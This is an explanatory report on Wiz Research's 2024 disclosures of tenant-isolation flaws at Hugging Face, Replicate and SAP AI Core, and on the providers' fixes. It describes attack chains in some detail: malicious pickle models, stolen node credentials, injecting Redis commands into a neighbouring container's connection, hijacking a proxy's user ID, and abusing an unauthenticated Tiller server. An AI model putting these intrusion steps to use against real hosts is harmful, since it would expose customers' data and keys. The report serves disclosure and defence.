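# Wiz Research on tenant isolation flaws in Replicate and SAP AI Core

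## Why can one customer's AI model endanger the other customers of a hosting service?

In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz published reports on three services that run AI models for paying customers, first Hugging Face, then Replicate, and then SAP AI Core, which belongs to the German software company SAP. Each time, Wiz's researchers started as ordinary users, submitted their own model or job, and used it to reach systems that also served other customers. Wiz told the companies about the flaws before publishing, and the companies fixed them.

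Customers of an AI-as-a-service provider train or run AI models on the provider's computers. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. For large models, it requires powerful graphics processors that many customers would rather rent than buy. Each customer is a tenant of the provider's infrastructure. Tenant isolation means the barriers that keep one tenant from reading or changing what belongs to another, and cross-tenant access occurs when those barriers fail. The barriers protect private models, training data and the prompts people type, and in some services also the passwords and keys to a customer's accounts with other companies.

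Giving every customer separate machines would remove much of the danger, but a private model that gets a few requests an hour would leave its processor idle for most of the day. *Multi-tenancy*, a guide by the maintainers of Kubernetes, the software all three services ran on, says that sharing saves money and simplifies administration, and that cost is frequently a critical concern for a vendor who runs the same service for many customers. The guide lists separate clusters, or even separate hardware, as an option for more extreme cases.

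### What tenants share

The usual barrier between tenants is the container, a packaged program that runs apart from the other programs on its machine. The separation is incomplete because all the containers on a machine share one operating system kernel, the core software that controls memory, disks and network connections. The Kubernetes maintainers rank containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines because each virtual machine has its own kernel. Security researchers use the term "container escape" for an attack that exploits a flaw to break out of a container into the machine that runs it.

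Kubernetes places and manages containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and a node may run work for several tenants. The smallest unit Kubernetes runs is a pod, which holds one or more containers. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, a pod is meant for programs that work closely together, so its containers share a network address and a set of ports, and can share storage. Providers use this to place a helper container, or sidecar, beside the customer's own. Kubernetes' *Sidecar Containers* lists logging, monitoring and security among the jobs such helpers handle. This arrangement creates a risk in a hosting service, because the provider's helper, with whatever access the provider gave it, shares a network connection with a stranger's program. Both the Replicate and SAP cases involved a helper of this kind.

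Every pod in a Kubernetes cluster can also communicate with every other pod by default, and the traffic is unencrypted. An operator can write network policies to block this communication, but the policies have no effect if the cluster's networking software does not support them.

Each node has its own credentials, which it needs to receive instructions from the cluster's control software and report back. If a provider reserves whole nodes for one tenant, a container escape exposes only that tenant's pods, but the Kubernetes maintainers warn that a skilled attacker could still use the node's permissions to reach workloads on other nodes. Moving from one compromised system to others on the same network is called lateral movement.

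The maintainers recommend sandboxing untrusted code, which means running each pod inside a virtual machine or on a substitute kernel. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* similarly advises that a provider will probably need both sandboxed pods and strict network rules if it must assume that tenants run untrusted code. This advice applies to an AI host if a customer's model counts as code.

### Models as programs

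A model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which do nothing by themselves, but the files that store them can contain instructions that run code. PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for building models, by default saves weights with pickle, Python's general method for turning objects in memory into a file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Some of the instructions fetch a function by name, and another calls that function with arguments taken from the file. These instructions are meant for reconstructing complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs any program the attacker supplies, and the victim only has to load the file. Python's *pickle* documentation contrasts the format with JSON, a plain text format for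 data, where loading an untrusted file does not in itself let anyone run code.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between code-based model formats, such as pickle, and data-based ones, which hold only content of a fixed kind. Safetensors, which began at Hugging Face, is data-based. A Safetensors file has a short header that describes the arrays of numbers, followed by the raw numbers, and contains no instructions for the loader to carry out. By 2026, it had become the default format on Hugging Face's Hub, the public site where people share models (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

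Even so, pickle is still in use. *PickleBall* (2025) found that downloads of Hugging Face repositories with pickle files were rising, and that many owners kept an old pickle copy after converting a model to Safetensors. Repositories with both formats drew 1.7 billion downloads a month, though some of those downloads may not have involved the pickle file. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Pickle is therefore a minority format among recent popular models, but a host that refused it would still turn away models that people want to run.

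One way to make pickle less dangerous is to restrict what a file may do while it loads. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has done this by default, allowing only the functions on an approved list. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki expected this to improve safety "incrementally". The restricted loader later turned out to have a flaw that let a crafted file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code, according to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026).

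The other defence is a scanner, which reads the instructions without carrying them out and flags suspicious ones. Hugging Face scans uploads this way and warns users that the method is not foolproof. It can miss malicious models and flag harmless ones. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle models on the platform and criticised the scanner for relying on a list of known dangerous functions. Qin and colleagues found that the same scanner wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

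Using Safetensors for every model would not remove the danger, because the format protects only the loading of the weights. Some models come with extra Python code for building the network that the weights fill, and that code can also run at loading time. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines this problem. Replicate accepts whole container images. An image is the stored copy from which a container starts, and on Replicate it holds the model, its libraries and a small web server. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers built an image with their own code in it. A safe weights file inside such an image would protect nobody, because the customer also supplies the program that reads it. A training job is also a program that the customer writes. Wiz's *SAPwned* says that the researchers could run their own code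 on SAP AI Core "by design – no vulnerability needed". A complete ban on pickle would have closed only one of the two routes that Wiz used at Hugging Face, the one through the service that runs uploaded models, and none of those it used at Replicate or SAP.

### Wiz's project and its first report

Wiz had looked for failures of tenant isolation before it turned to AI. In Azure Database for PostgreSQL, a Microsoft database service, it had found a chain of flaws that let one customer read other customers' databases. AI hosting interested the team because it lets strangers run code as a normal part of the product, while attackers elsewhere have to find a way to do so. The researchers therefore wanted to know what that code could reach, or, in the words of Wiz's report on Hugging Face, whether the model's environment was "isolated enough".

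Wiz Research published its findings on Hugging Face in April 2024, then on Replicate, and on SAP in July. It presented the work in August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Google has owned Wiz since March 2026 and paid $32 billion for it, according to SecurityWeek's *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes* (2026). Wiz sells cloud security products, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that cloud isolation is weak. That is a reason to look closely at what each report documents, but less of a reason to doubt the flaws themselves, which the providers fixed.

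SC Media's *Private AI models customer data at risk to cross tenant attacks* cites a Forbes figure that 50,000 organisations, including Microsoft and Google, kept models and data on Hugging Face. Besides the Hub, the company ran the Inference API, which let people try a model without installing anything. Hugging Face's scanners flagged dangerous pickle files, but the Inference API still ran models they had flagged.

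The researchers copied GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and altered the copy so that loading it would also run their code. When they uploaded it as a private model and sent it a request, the code ran in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster that Hugging Face rented from Amazon.

So far, the service was running a stranger's program in a container, roughly as designed. Then the boundary between the pod and its node failed. Amazon provides each rented machine with a metadata service, an internal address where the machine can collect its own credentials. Pods on the machine could use that address too. The researchers collected the node's Amazon identity and exchanged it for a token that Kubernetes accepted as the node's own. The exchange required the cluster's name, which they tried and failed to guess. But the node's identity had permission to list the company's rented machines, and a label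 on those machines gave the name.

The researchers used the node's privileges to list the pods in the cluster and read secrets, the passwords and keys that Kubernetes stores for programs. Wiz wrote that this proved lateral movement was possible. It called the open metadata service a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default on Amazon's Kubernetes service, and had already built a public training exercise around the same technique. Wiz recommended a setting that prevents pods from reaching the metadata service.

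It is harder to establish how far the researchers went from there. In the technical part of the report, Wiz wrote only that secrets in shared environments "may often lead to" cross-tenant access. Wiz later made a stronger claim in a short incident summary, writing that the team had accessed other customers' models, applications and datasets. Hillai Ben-Sasson, one of the researchers, said of the three providers together that "we accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", as quoted in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). These claims may well be true, but readers cannot check them against the report, because the published steps for Hugging Face stop once the researchers have the node's identity and the secrets. The report's introduction also mentions container escape techniques, but the steps that follow include no escape in the strict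 sense, because the researchers' code stayed in its pod and used the node's identity over the network.

The second finding concerned Spaces, another Hugging Face service, which hosts small AI applications. A customer supplies a recipe from which Hugging Face builds a container image. Wiz first put its code in the part of the recipe that runs when the finished application starts, and found that environment restrictive and well isolated. The team then moved the code to the part that runs during the build. The build machine was connected to an internal registry where Hugging Face stored finished images, including those of other customers. Access was so loosely limited that the researchers could have downloaded or overwritten any of them.

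Write access of this kind is arguably the more serious problem. An attacker who replaced an image could have put altered software into another customer's application, through no fault of that customer. Wiz did not report replacing anyone's image. It advised providers to require a login even for registries that only their own systems should reach. Hugging Face had protected the stage where it expected strangers' code to run but had assumed the stage before it was safe.

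Hugging Face replied in its own post that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit. Most of the post dealt with the pickle file format. The company considered banning the format, doing nothing, or finding a middle way, and chose the middle way "for now". It kept pickle files on the platform but scanned them, added warning labels and encouraged people to use Safetensors instead. It said that eventually ending support for pickle was "not out of the question". Hugging Face also complained that other open-source projects and the large technology and security firms had left it to carry most of this burden.

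A pickle file got the attacker's code into the Inference API, but it gave the attacker control only of their own pod. The metadata service and the registry deserve more emphasis than pickle, because they put other customers in danger and any other code running in the same places could have used them. Hugging Face touched on this in one item of its list, writing that it had to "significantly segment" the areas in which models run.

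Hugging Face had also become a Wiz customer by the time the two posts appeared, so both public accounts of the episode come from companies that were doing business with each other. Hugging Face used Wiz's products to find vulnerabilities and check the configuration of its cloud systems, and Wiz said a penetration test was under way to confirm the fixes.

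## How did a malicious model on Replicate reach other customers' requests?

Replicate runs a public catalogue of AI models that people can try or build into their own software. Customers can also adapt a listed model, upload their own, or have Replicate host a private one. Replicate was an independent company when Wiz examined it, but Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, later announced that Replicate was joining it.

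Wiz's researchers reached a queue of Replicate customers' requests through a network connection that belonged to the container next to theirs. At Hugging Face, their code had used the identity of the machine it ran on, but they got no such identity at Replicate.

### Cog and the customer's container

Customers package their models for Replicate with an open-source tool called Cog. According to Replicate's *Cog* (2026), Andreas Jansson and Ben Firshman created it because researchers often needed an engineer's help to turn a model into a working service. The customer supplies a configuration file listing the software the model needs and a Python program that loads the model and answers requests. Cog uses these to build a container image, which includes a web server that receives inputs and returns outputs. Customers can also run the image on their own machines.

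Wiz packaged its own code with Cog, uploaded it, and sent it a request through Replicate's usual interface. The code ran in a container on a Kubernetes cluster hosted on Google's cloud. It ran as root, the Linux administrator account, though root inside a container usually has much less power than root on the machine itself. Linux divides root's powers into about 40 permissions called capabilities, as senyuuri explains in *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, and a container may have only some of them.

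Two ordinary precautions limited what the researchers could do from the pod. It was unprivileged, so they had no easy way to break out of the container to the node. It also had no service account, the identity that programs use to communicate with Kubernetes, so they could not use the cluster's control software to look up other pods or retrieve the cluster's secrets.

### The neighbour's connection

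The researchers then looked at the open network connections in their environment. One led to another machine, but no program they could see was using it.

Linux separates containers using namespaces, each of which gives a program a private view of one kind of resource, such as the running programs, the files or the network. senyuuri describes a namespace as a boundary on what a program can see, which is weaker than a security boundary. On Replicate, the customer's container had its own list of running programs but shared its view of the network with a second container in the same pod. The researchers could therefore see the second container's network connection, but not the programs running in it.

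This is normal within a pod, but Wiz wrote that development teams often do not know it. Wiz had seen the same pattern elsewhere and had already built a training exercise around it.

Wiz did not name the neighbouring container, but it was very probably a helper that Replicate placed beside each model. *Request Lifecycle Management*, a later engineering comparison of Replicate with Cloudflare's own AI service, describes a component called Director that takes requests from a queue, hands them to the Cog server and reports the results. A helper with that job would need a permanent connection to the queue.

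The researchers could exploit the neighbour's unencrypted connection because their container had the capabilities CAP_NET_RAW, which lets a program read and build network packets directly, and CAP_NET_ADMIN, which lets it change network settings. They read the traffic and recognised the protocol of Redis, an open-source program that stores data in memory for fast access. The server's network name confirmed this, and the traffic showed that Redis was running some kind of queue.

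When the researchers opened their own connection to the Redis server, it required a password, and they could not find one in their pod. But Redis checks the password only once per connection and then accepts the commands that arrive on it, and the neighbouring container had already authenticated its connection.

The researchers used their network privileges to inject packets into the neighbouring container's connection to Redis. On an unencrypted connection, the receiving computer identifies the sender only by the network addresses at each end and a running count of the data sent. Anyone who can watch the traffic can see both and imitate the sender's next message. Wiz tried this with a harmless request for information about the server, and it worked because Redis could not distinguish the command from one sent by the neighbouring container.

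The password still stopped attackers from opening new connections, but not from writing into one that was already open. Replicate had relied on the boundary between its helper and the customer's code, but the two were not separated on the network.

The helper's login also seems to have given it much more access than its task required. A helper that serves one model needs only that model's requests. The researchers used its connection to explore the server and concluded that the server managed requests and responses for multiple customers.

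### One request in the queue

Suppose a law firm sends a contract to a model on Replicate and asks for a summary. Replicate adds the request to the queue because every copy of the model may be busy. A helper collects the request when a copy is free. The firm can check back for the result or ask Replicate to notify it.

Wiz found four kinds of information in a queue entry:

- identifiers for the model
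- the input, which here would be the contract and the instruction to summarise it
- some metadata about the user who sent the request
- a notification address, or webhook, which receives a message whenever there is news about the request

The researchers targeted the notification address, testing on a request from a second Replicate account of their own. Redis stored the queue as a stream, a kind of list where programs can add entries but can't edit existing ones. The researchers therefore made Redis remove the entry, replace the notification address with that of a server they controlled, and put the altered entry back.

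The request then went through as usual, except that the notifications went to Wiz's server, one with the input and another with the output. In the example, an attacker would now have both the contract and the summary without having accessed the law firm's account or the container that ran its model.

Wiz also showed that its server could change the output. It did not explain this step in detail, but the later design in *Request Lifecycle Management* suggests how it could work. In that design, the helper reports results to Replicate's own interface, which passes them on to the customer. If the address in the entry already pointed to that interface in January 2024, Wiz's server had taken the interface's place and could pass on a different answer. The law firm might then receive a summary that left out a penalty clause, and would have little reason to suspect it because it came from the service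 the firm had paid for.

The researchers had placed their server on the public internet because they were not sure that Replicate's system could reach their pod. The messages arrived, so Replicate evidently did not stop its system from sending a customer's input and output to an unfamiliar outside address. A list of permitted destinations might have blocked this version of the attack, but the researchers would still have controlled the queue.

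### From a test account to other customers

Wiz's use of a second account of its own does not weaken the demonstration much. Tenant isolation should have separated Wiz's two accounts just as it should separate those of two strangers, so the researchers could show that it had failed without redirecting a stranger's request.

Wiz's larger claims depend on inference. It wrote that an attacker could have gained access to "the AI prompts and results of all Replicate's platform customers". The same technique would presumably have worked on any entry in the same Redis server, but an attacker could have reached all customers this way only if that server handled everyone's requests. In Replicate's later design, each cluster has its own Redis. If that was already true in January 2024, an attacker in one cluster would have reached only the customers whose requests went there. Wiz called the server "centralized"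 but did not say how many customers it served.

An attacker would also have had to change an entry before the model finished with it. In the later design, Replicate keeps its lasting records in a separate database and uses the queue only for requests in transit. An intruder in such a queue could watch and alter traffic for as long as the access lasted, but would not find an archive of all past requests. Such access would still be a serious breach for a customer who sends personal data to a model all day.

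Wiz also wrote that an attacker could have queried customers' private models, though it did not report querying any. An attacker would have to add a queue entry that named another customer's model and gave the attacker's own address for the answer. This is plausible because the researchers had already put an altered entry into the queue and chosen where its result went.

A successful query would give an attacker the model's answers but not its weights. Wiz warned that queries could expose sensitive training data, but the attacker would also have to get the model to reveal it. Wiz's broader warning, that attackers might reach millions of private models and applications stored with AI hosts, fits Hugging Face's image registry better than Replicate's queue. The flaw Wiz found at Replicate mainly endangered the privacy of requests and the integrity of results.

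### Replicate's response

Wiz reported the flaw to Replicate in January 2024. In Replicate's account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, Nick Stenning wrote that the company deployed a full mitigation within 24 hours, encrypting all its internal traffic and removing certain network privileges from the containers that run customers' models. Wiz praised the response, writing that it had "rarely encountered such professionalism and expertise". Wiz published its findings in May 2024, a little over a month after the Hugging Face report, according to The Hacker News.

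Either change would probably have stopped the attack at the neighbour's connection. With encryption, the two ends of a connection share a secret key. Without that key, an attacker in the pod could not read the queue's traffic, and the receiver would reject any command the attacker inserted. The attacker might still be able to disrupt the connection.

Removing the network privileges stops the attack slightly earlier. If a customer's code cannot capture or build packets, it cannot read or imitate the neighbour's traffic, even if Replicate someday leaves a connection unencrypted by mistake. Each change therefore protects against a failure of the other.

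Stenning reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Wiz made the stronger claim that no customer data was compromised. Stenning's wording is safer, because this attack would have been hard to detect afterwards. An injected command arrived over the helper's own connection, so Redis login records would have looked normal. A redirected request might have left a clearer trace if Replicate logged the addresses it sent results to.

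Neither company reported replacing the shared queue with separate queues for each customer, or limiting each helper's login to the requests for its own model. In the later design, each model has its own stream, but many customers' streams still share one Redis system per cluster. Since October 2024, Replicate has also, by default, assigned each customer to only some of the queue's subdivisions. *Request Lifecycle Management* gives the reason as fairness, so that one customer's large batch doesn't hold up everyone else.

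The two fixes closed Wiz's path to the queue, but they did not reduce what an intruder could do after reaching it another way. For example, encryption offers little protection against an attacker who escapes from the container to the node, because the helper and its key are on the same machine. Wiz later found such an escape through a flaw in NVIDIA's software. Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) said in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* that they had worked with Replicate and others to fix the flaw.

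## How did an ordinary SAP AI Core account gain control of the whole cluster?

An attacker with access to Replicate's queue could read and alter customers' requests. A breach of SAP AI Core could spread well beyond SAP, because the service also stored keys to its customers' accounts with other companies. Wiz's researchers tested whether an attacker could get those keys. Starting from a customer account with only basic permissions, they gained administrator rights over the cluster.

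SAP had been running other companies' software for far longer than Hugging Face or Replicate. *Isolation or Hallucination?* (2024), Wiz's announcement of its Black Hat talk, grouped SAP with Microsoft Azure among the "mature cloud companies".

### Why AI Core holds customers' keys

AI Core is part of SAP's cloud platform for building business applications. A company might use it to train a model that sorts customer complaints and then run that model as a web service. According to SAP's guide to the service (2026), customers bring most of the materials from elsewhere. The job descriptions come from the customer's code repository, the container images from an image registry, and the training data from a storage account with a cloud company such as Amazon. Finished models go back to the storage account.

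AI Core needs credentials to fetch all this, so customers register them with SAP. The guide has separate procedures for storage keys, registry passwords, and "generic secrets", which can hold the login to anything else a job uses. Wiz's account held keys to its Amazon storage, a data store on SAP HANA (SAP's database), and Docker Hub, a public service for container images. Someone who stole such keys could read data that had never passed through AI Core, and the keys would work until the customer replaced them.

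A customer starts a job by submitting a file that describes the containers to run and some of their settings. Kubernetes then creates a pod from that file. Wiz ran its code in such a pod, which is an intended use of the product, but two controls restricted it. One was an admission controller, which checks the settings of each new pod and rejects any that break the operator's rules. It blocked the dangerous options the researchers tried, such as running as root. The other was a sidecar from Istio, an open-source system for managing traffic between programs in a cluster. It blocked nearly all the pod's access to SAP's internal network.

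### Bug 1: the proxy's identity

Istio's sidecar is a proxy. Rules inside the pod send every other program's connections through it, and it allows or refuses them. The rules exempt the proxy's own connections, which would otherwise loop back to it endlessly. They identify the proxy by its user ID, the number Linux attaches to a running program to record whose permissions it has.

AI Core let customers choose the user ID their code ran under. The admission controller blocked root's ID but allowed all others, including the one reserved for the proxy, whose traffic was exempt from restrictions. When the researchers ran their code under the proxy's ID, their traffic was exempt too.

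Customers could bypass the filter because SAP had put it inside their own pod and let them set the one attribute it relied on, the user ID. Blocking root and exempting one user ID from the filter each look reasonable separately. Root is the identity that matters most on an ordinary Linux machine, and an exemption based on a user ID works as long as nobody else can take that ID.

The admission controller also failed to block a setting that makes the containers in a pod share one list of running programs. With this setting, the researchers could look into the proxy's container and read its configuration, whereas on Replicate they could see the neighbouring container's connection but not its programs. The configuration included an access token for Istiod, the central server that sends the cluster's proxies their instructions. The researchers used the token to read more configurations, which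 showed part of what was on the internal network.

### Bugs 2 to 5: the services behind the proxy

The researchers could now scan the network for other services. The first one they describe is Loki, an open-source program that collects logs. The second bug was that anyone on the internal network could request Loki's configuration, which included the Amazon keys that Loki used to store its logs. The keys opened a large collection of logs from AI Core's own services and from customers' pods. According to Wiz, SAP says that the logs from its services aren't sensitive. That assurance does not seem to cover the customers' logs, which could contain anything the customers' programs printed.

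The third bug directly exposed customers' files on six shared network drives from Amazon's Elastic File System. Wiz describes such drives as public by default, meaning that anyone who can reach one over the network can view and edit its files without a password. SAP's drives still had that default. They contained large amounts of code and training data in folders labelled by customer ID, but the labels did not restrict access. According to SAP's guide, customers keep their data in their own storage accounts and AI Core caches some of it for processing, so the drives may have held working copies. An attacker who changed a training set there could still have altered the model that the customer trained from it.

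Wiz next found a server named Tiller, which it called its most interesting discovery. Tiller is part of version 2 of Helm, a tool for installing programs on a Kubernetes cluster. It runs inside the cluster and carries out the operator's requests. By default, Tiller accepts requests from anyone who can reach it, and SAP had not added a login. Helm's developers had already removed Tiller from version 3, released in 2019.

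To exploit the fourth bug, the researchers only had to query Tiller. Its response contained credentials for SAP's internal registry of container images and for an internal Artifactory server, which holds other software builds. An attacker could have used them to copy SAP's software and perhaps find customer data in it. The credentials also allowed changes, so an attacker could have planted code in software that SAP would later run. Hugging Face's open registry had put customers' applications at similar risk, but the images at SAP were part of the provider's own service.

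Kovacs wrote in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access* that the researchers "managed to read and modify" SAP's images. Wiz is more careful, saying that its access allowed both and describing tampering only as something an attacker could have done.

The fifth bug was that Tiller also accepted installations from anyone. The researchers prepared a package that would start a pod with administrator rights over the cluster, and sent it to Tiller to install. Tiller must already have had very broad rights, which any program on the network could use by sending it a package.

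These rights removed the main separation between customers. According to SAP's guide, AI Core gives each tenant its own Kubernetes namespace, a division of the cluster (different from the Linux namespaces that separate containers). An administrator of the whole cluster can work in every namespace, so an attacker could have entered other customers' pods, copied their models and data, changed the models' answers, and read the keys that customers had registered. Wiz did not say how many customers shared the cluster.

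The first bug let the researchers reach these services, which had been inaccessible to them. Several required no login, and Wiz concluded that SAP had treated its internal network as trusted. Wiz argued that the bypass might have been only "a minor security incident" if those services had been better protected. The weaknesses behind the proxy were largely independent of one another, so removing Tiller, for example, would have left the customers' files open.

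Wiz and some outside analysts disagreed about the underlying cause. Wiz attributed the problem to the ability to run malicious models and training jobs. *SAP security holes raise questions about the rush to AI* (Schuman, 2024) quotes Jeff Pollard of the research firm Forrester, who saw faults of configuration and infrastructure that could endanger data "in any cloud instance of any type". Pollard's description fits the individual bugs better, since a log collector, a file share and an installation server have no special connection with AI. But Wiz's account explains how the researchers got near those services, because AI Core let every customer run programs with only one barrier between the programs and the services.

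### The first fix and the bypass

Wiz reported its findings to SAP on January 25, 2024, and SAP assigned a case number two days later. On February 16, SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the relevant keys and passwords. On February 28, Wiz reported that it had bypassed the fix using two new vulnerabilities. SAP had fixed everything by May 15, and Wiz published its findings on July 17.

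Wiz did not say which flaw SAP fixed in February or which two flaws Wiz then used to get around the fix. Kovacs counts five bugs reported in January and February, so the two may be among the five that Wiz later published. SAP probably first closed the way past the proxy and left at least some of the services behind it open. In that case, the fix would have worked only until someone found another way past the proxy, which took Wiz less than two weeks. Replacing the keys would not have helped much either if anyone could still get the new ones from Tiller.

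Fixing one link in the attack chain stops the demonstrated attack, so a provider that repeats the demonstration will see it fail. The other links remain available to other attackers. Replicate's fixes had the same limitation.

SAP's current rules are stricter about pod settings, which Wiz exploited in the first step of the attack. The 2026 guide requires customers' pods to run under one user ID and one group ID, and the service rejects pods with any other value. In early 2024 the admission controller blocked a list of forbidden settings, and it failed because SAP had left some dangerous ones off the list. Allowing only one value for each ID means SAP doesn't have to list the dangerous ones. The guide also requires pods to drop all Linux capabilities, including those that let Wiz read and inject traffic on Replicate. It is unclear whether these rules date from the 2024 fixes.

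SAP said little in public about the episode. Wiz wrote that SAP had acknowledged the fixes on the web page where it thanks outside researchers. A later edition of that page, *Acknowledgments to Security Researchers* (2025), lists researchers by month but does not describe what they found. Schuman reports one further statement, that SAP had fixed all the problems before Wiz published.

SAP normally announces flaws in numbered bulletins called Security Notes. *Vulnerabilities Affecting SAP AI Services*, an analysis by Onapsis, a company that specialises in SAP security, says that these flaws did not require one because SAP fixed them in its own cloud and customers had nothing to change. Customers therefore depend mainly on Wiz for an account of what went wrong. SAP's *Is My Data Shared with Others?*, a lesson for customers, now states that "strict isolation ensures that no cross-customer access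 is possible", which would have been untrue in January 2024.

### Was customer data compromised?

Wiz reports that its researchers gained access to customers' private files and to credentials for customers' AWS, Azure and SAP HANA accounts. It also writes that "No customer data was compromised". Both statements can be true only if "compromised" means more than an outsider gaining access.

The technical part of the report helps to settle what happened with the credentials. Five of the sets that Wiz says it obtained belonged to SAP:

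- the Istio token
- the Amazon keys for Loki's logs
- the credentials for SAP's internal image registry
- the credentials for the Artifactory server
- a key to images that SAP kept on Google's registry, which the researchers found with their administrator rights

The other three were the keys to Wiz's own Amazon, HANA and Docker Hub accounts. The researchers used their administrator rights to retrieve these keys in readable form.

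Wiz does not describe reading any other customer's keys, and it does not mention Azure credentials in the technical part. When Wiz writes in the summary that the researchers gained access to customers' credentials, it probably means that they could have read them. The evidence that they could is strong, because administrator rights cover the whole cluster, so the method that returned Wiz's own keys should have worked on anyone's. As on Replicate, Wiz needed only its own account for the test.

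The researchers listed the contents of the shared drives, saw other customers' folders, and published partial listings from two of the six drives. They also listed files in the log storage. Even file names can reveal what a company is working on. Wiz says it could "freely access" the drives' contents, but it doesn't say whether anyone opened another customer's files.

By a strict standard, some confidentiality was lost, because outsiders saw information about other customers' files that SAP should have kept from them. Wiz probably meant that its researchers had not misused or damaged anything. That claim is believable, but it is much narrower than what most readers would take the sentence to mean.

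Hillai Ben-Sasson told TechTarget that the researchers had accessed millions of confidential artifacts, including models, data sets and code, and said that such intellectual property "can go for millions of dollars". Ben-Sasson did not break the figure down by provider, but SAP's drives held code and training data, so they probably contributed to it. "Accessed" seems more likely to mean that the researchers could have opened the files than that they did. That reading fits the published reports, which mostly document listings and permissions, whereas the other is difficult to reconcile with Wiz's assurance about SAP.

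Wiz also could not tell whether anyone else had used the same flaws before January 2024. Only SAP's records could show that, and neither Wiz's report nor the statement that Schuman attributes to SAP mentions a search of them. Such a search might not have settled the question, because the drives and Tiller required no login that would identify users.

Any earlier intruder might also have kept customers' keys. SAP could replace its own keys in February, but only customers can replace the keys to their Amazon accounts. Customers had no software to patch, as Onapsis said, but those who had registered keys with AI Core before the final fixes had good reason to replace them.

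## Is this a general weakness of AI hosting, and has it been corrected?

Replicate and SAP AI Core both let a customer's program reach systems that served other customers, though the faults differed. Wiz had already built PEACH, a framework for judging tenant isolation, based on flaws in ordinary cloud services such as Microsoft's Cosmos DB database. Wiz lists five things a provider should address, and both services fell short on most of them.

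| PEACH heading | What a provider should do | Replicate, early 2024 | SAP AI Core, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Give tenants and machines as few permissions as possible | Customers' containers could read and build network packets, and the helper's login opened many customers' requests | Customers could take the proxy's user ID, and Tiller could install programs with administrator rights |
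| Encryption | Encrypt each tenant's data with a separate key | Traffic to the queue was unencrypted | Anyone who reached the shared drives could read the files |
| Authentication | Make each tenant prove its identity with its own key | Redis asked for a password, but only once per connection | Tiller and the shared drives required no login |
| Connectivity | Block connections between machines unless the tenants involved approve them | Customers' code shared a network connection with a helper that was linked to the queue | Customers could bypass the filter between their code and the internal network |
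| Hygiene | Remove unneeded passwords, software and logs | Wiz found no password in its pod | Loki's configuration held Amazon keys, and Tiller was obsolete |

These headings measure how well a provider has built its barriers. Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* treats the kind of barrier, and whether tenants share an interface or each get their own copy, as separate questions. A provider could therefore do well on all five and still lose customers' data to a flaw in its container software.

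### AI or ordinary cloud mistakes?

Wiz argues that AI services are "more susceptible" to isolation failures because they let customers run what amounts to arbitrary code. The main objection is that nothing in the table is specific to AI. Schuman, reporting on the SAP flaws, judged that AI had played "a minor role", and Forrester's Jeff Pollard said that better isolation and configuration would have prevented them. In the same article, Vaibhav Malik, an architect at Cloudflare, came closer to Wiz's view, saying that the usual sandboxing methods often fall short in AI environments and that companies adopt AI faster than they secure it.

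The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, describes an AI platform as ordinary shared computing with "a thin AI veneer". But that AI layer lets attackers run code without breaking in, and it makes them harder to notice because the provider's records show only another training job.

Wiz has moved towards the view that AI security is largely ordinary cloud security. Wiz's Hillai Ben-Sasson said in August 2025 that AI security is "first and foremost infrastructure security", according to SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025). Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* concluded that AI did not appear to have brought an entirely new class of cloud risk in 2025, but had increased the number of places where familiar mistakes could occur.

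The remaining disagreement is about whether AI hosts fail more often than other cloud services. Showing that they do would require testing comparable samples of both, and nobody in this dispute offered such a comparison. Running customers' code can't fully explain any difference, because general container services do that too. Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure isolation across virtualization and Kubernetes platforms* notes that AI hosting adds pressure to share expensive graphics processors (GPUs). AI hosting also adds a layer of GPU software that many hosts have in common.

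Wiz's reports can't show how common these flaws are, because they describe break-ins that worked and don't show how many hosts Wiz tried to break into without success. Wiz's owner, Google, also runs a cloud that competes with some of the companies Wiz tests.

### One flaw at three providers

The shared GPU software provided the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a machine's GPUs, runs with the host machine's privileges while it sets up a container. It checked that certain files were inside the container before attaching them, but a specially built image could change where a file pointed between those two steps and expose the host's files.

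The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, affected the toolkit's default configuration, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail*. An attacker only needed to control the container image, which many AI hosts allow. NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete, and Wiz advised users to install a later version that fixed both the original flaw and the patch bypass.

Wiz's researchers used the flaw against Azure, Replicate and DigitalOcean, starting each time as an ordinary customer. In the abstract of *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), Ben-Sasson and Riancho listed three outcomes without matching them to providers: "minor impact", movement to other systems that alerted the provider's defenders, and a complete takeover of the service. An outside summary of their talk matches these outcomes to Azure, Replicate and DigitalOcean, in that order, and reports no access to other tenants on Azure. This fits "minor impact"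 if the escape led only to a machine that served no other customer.

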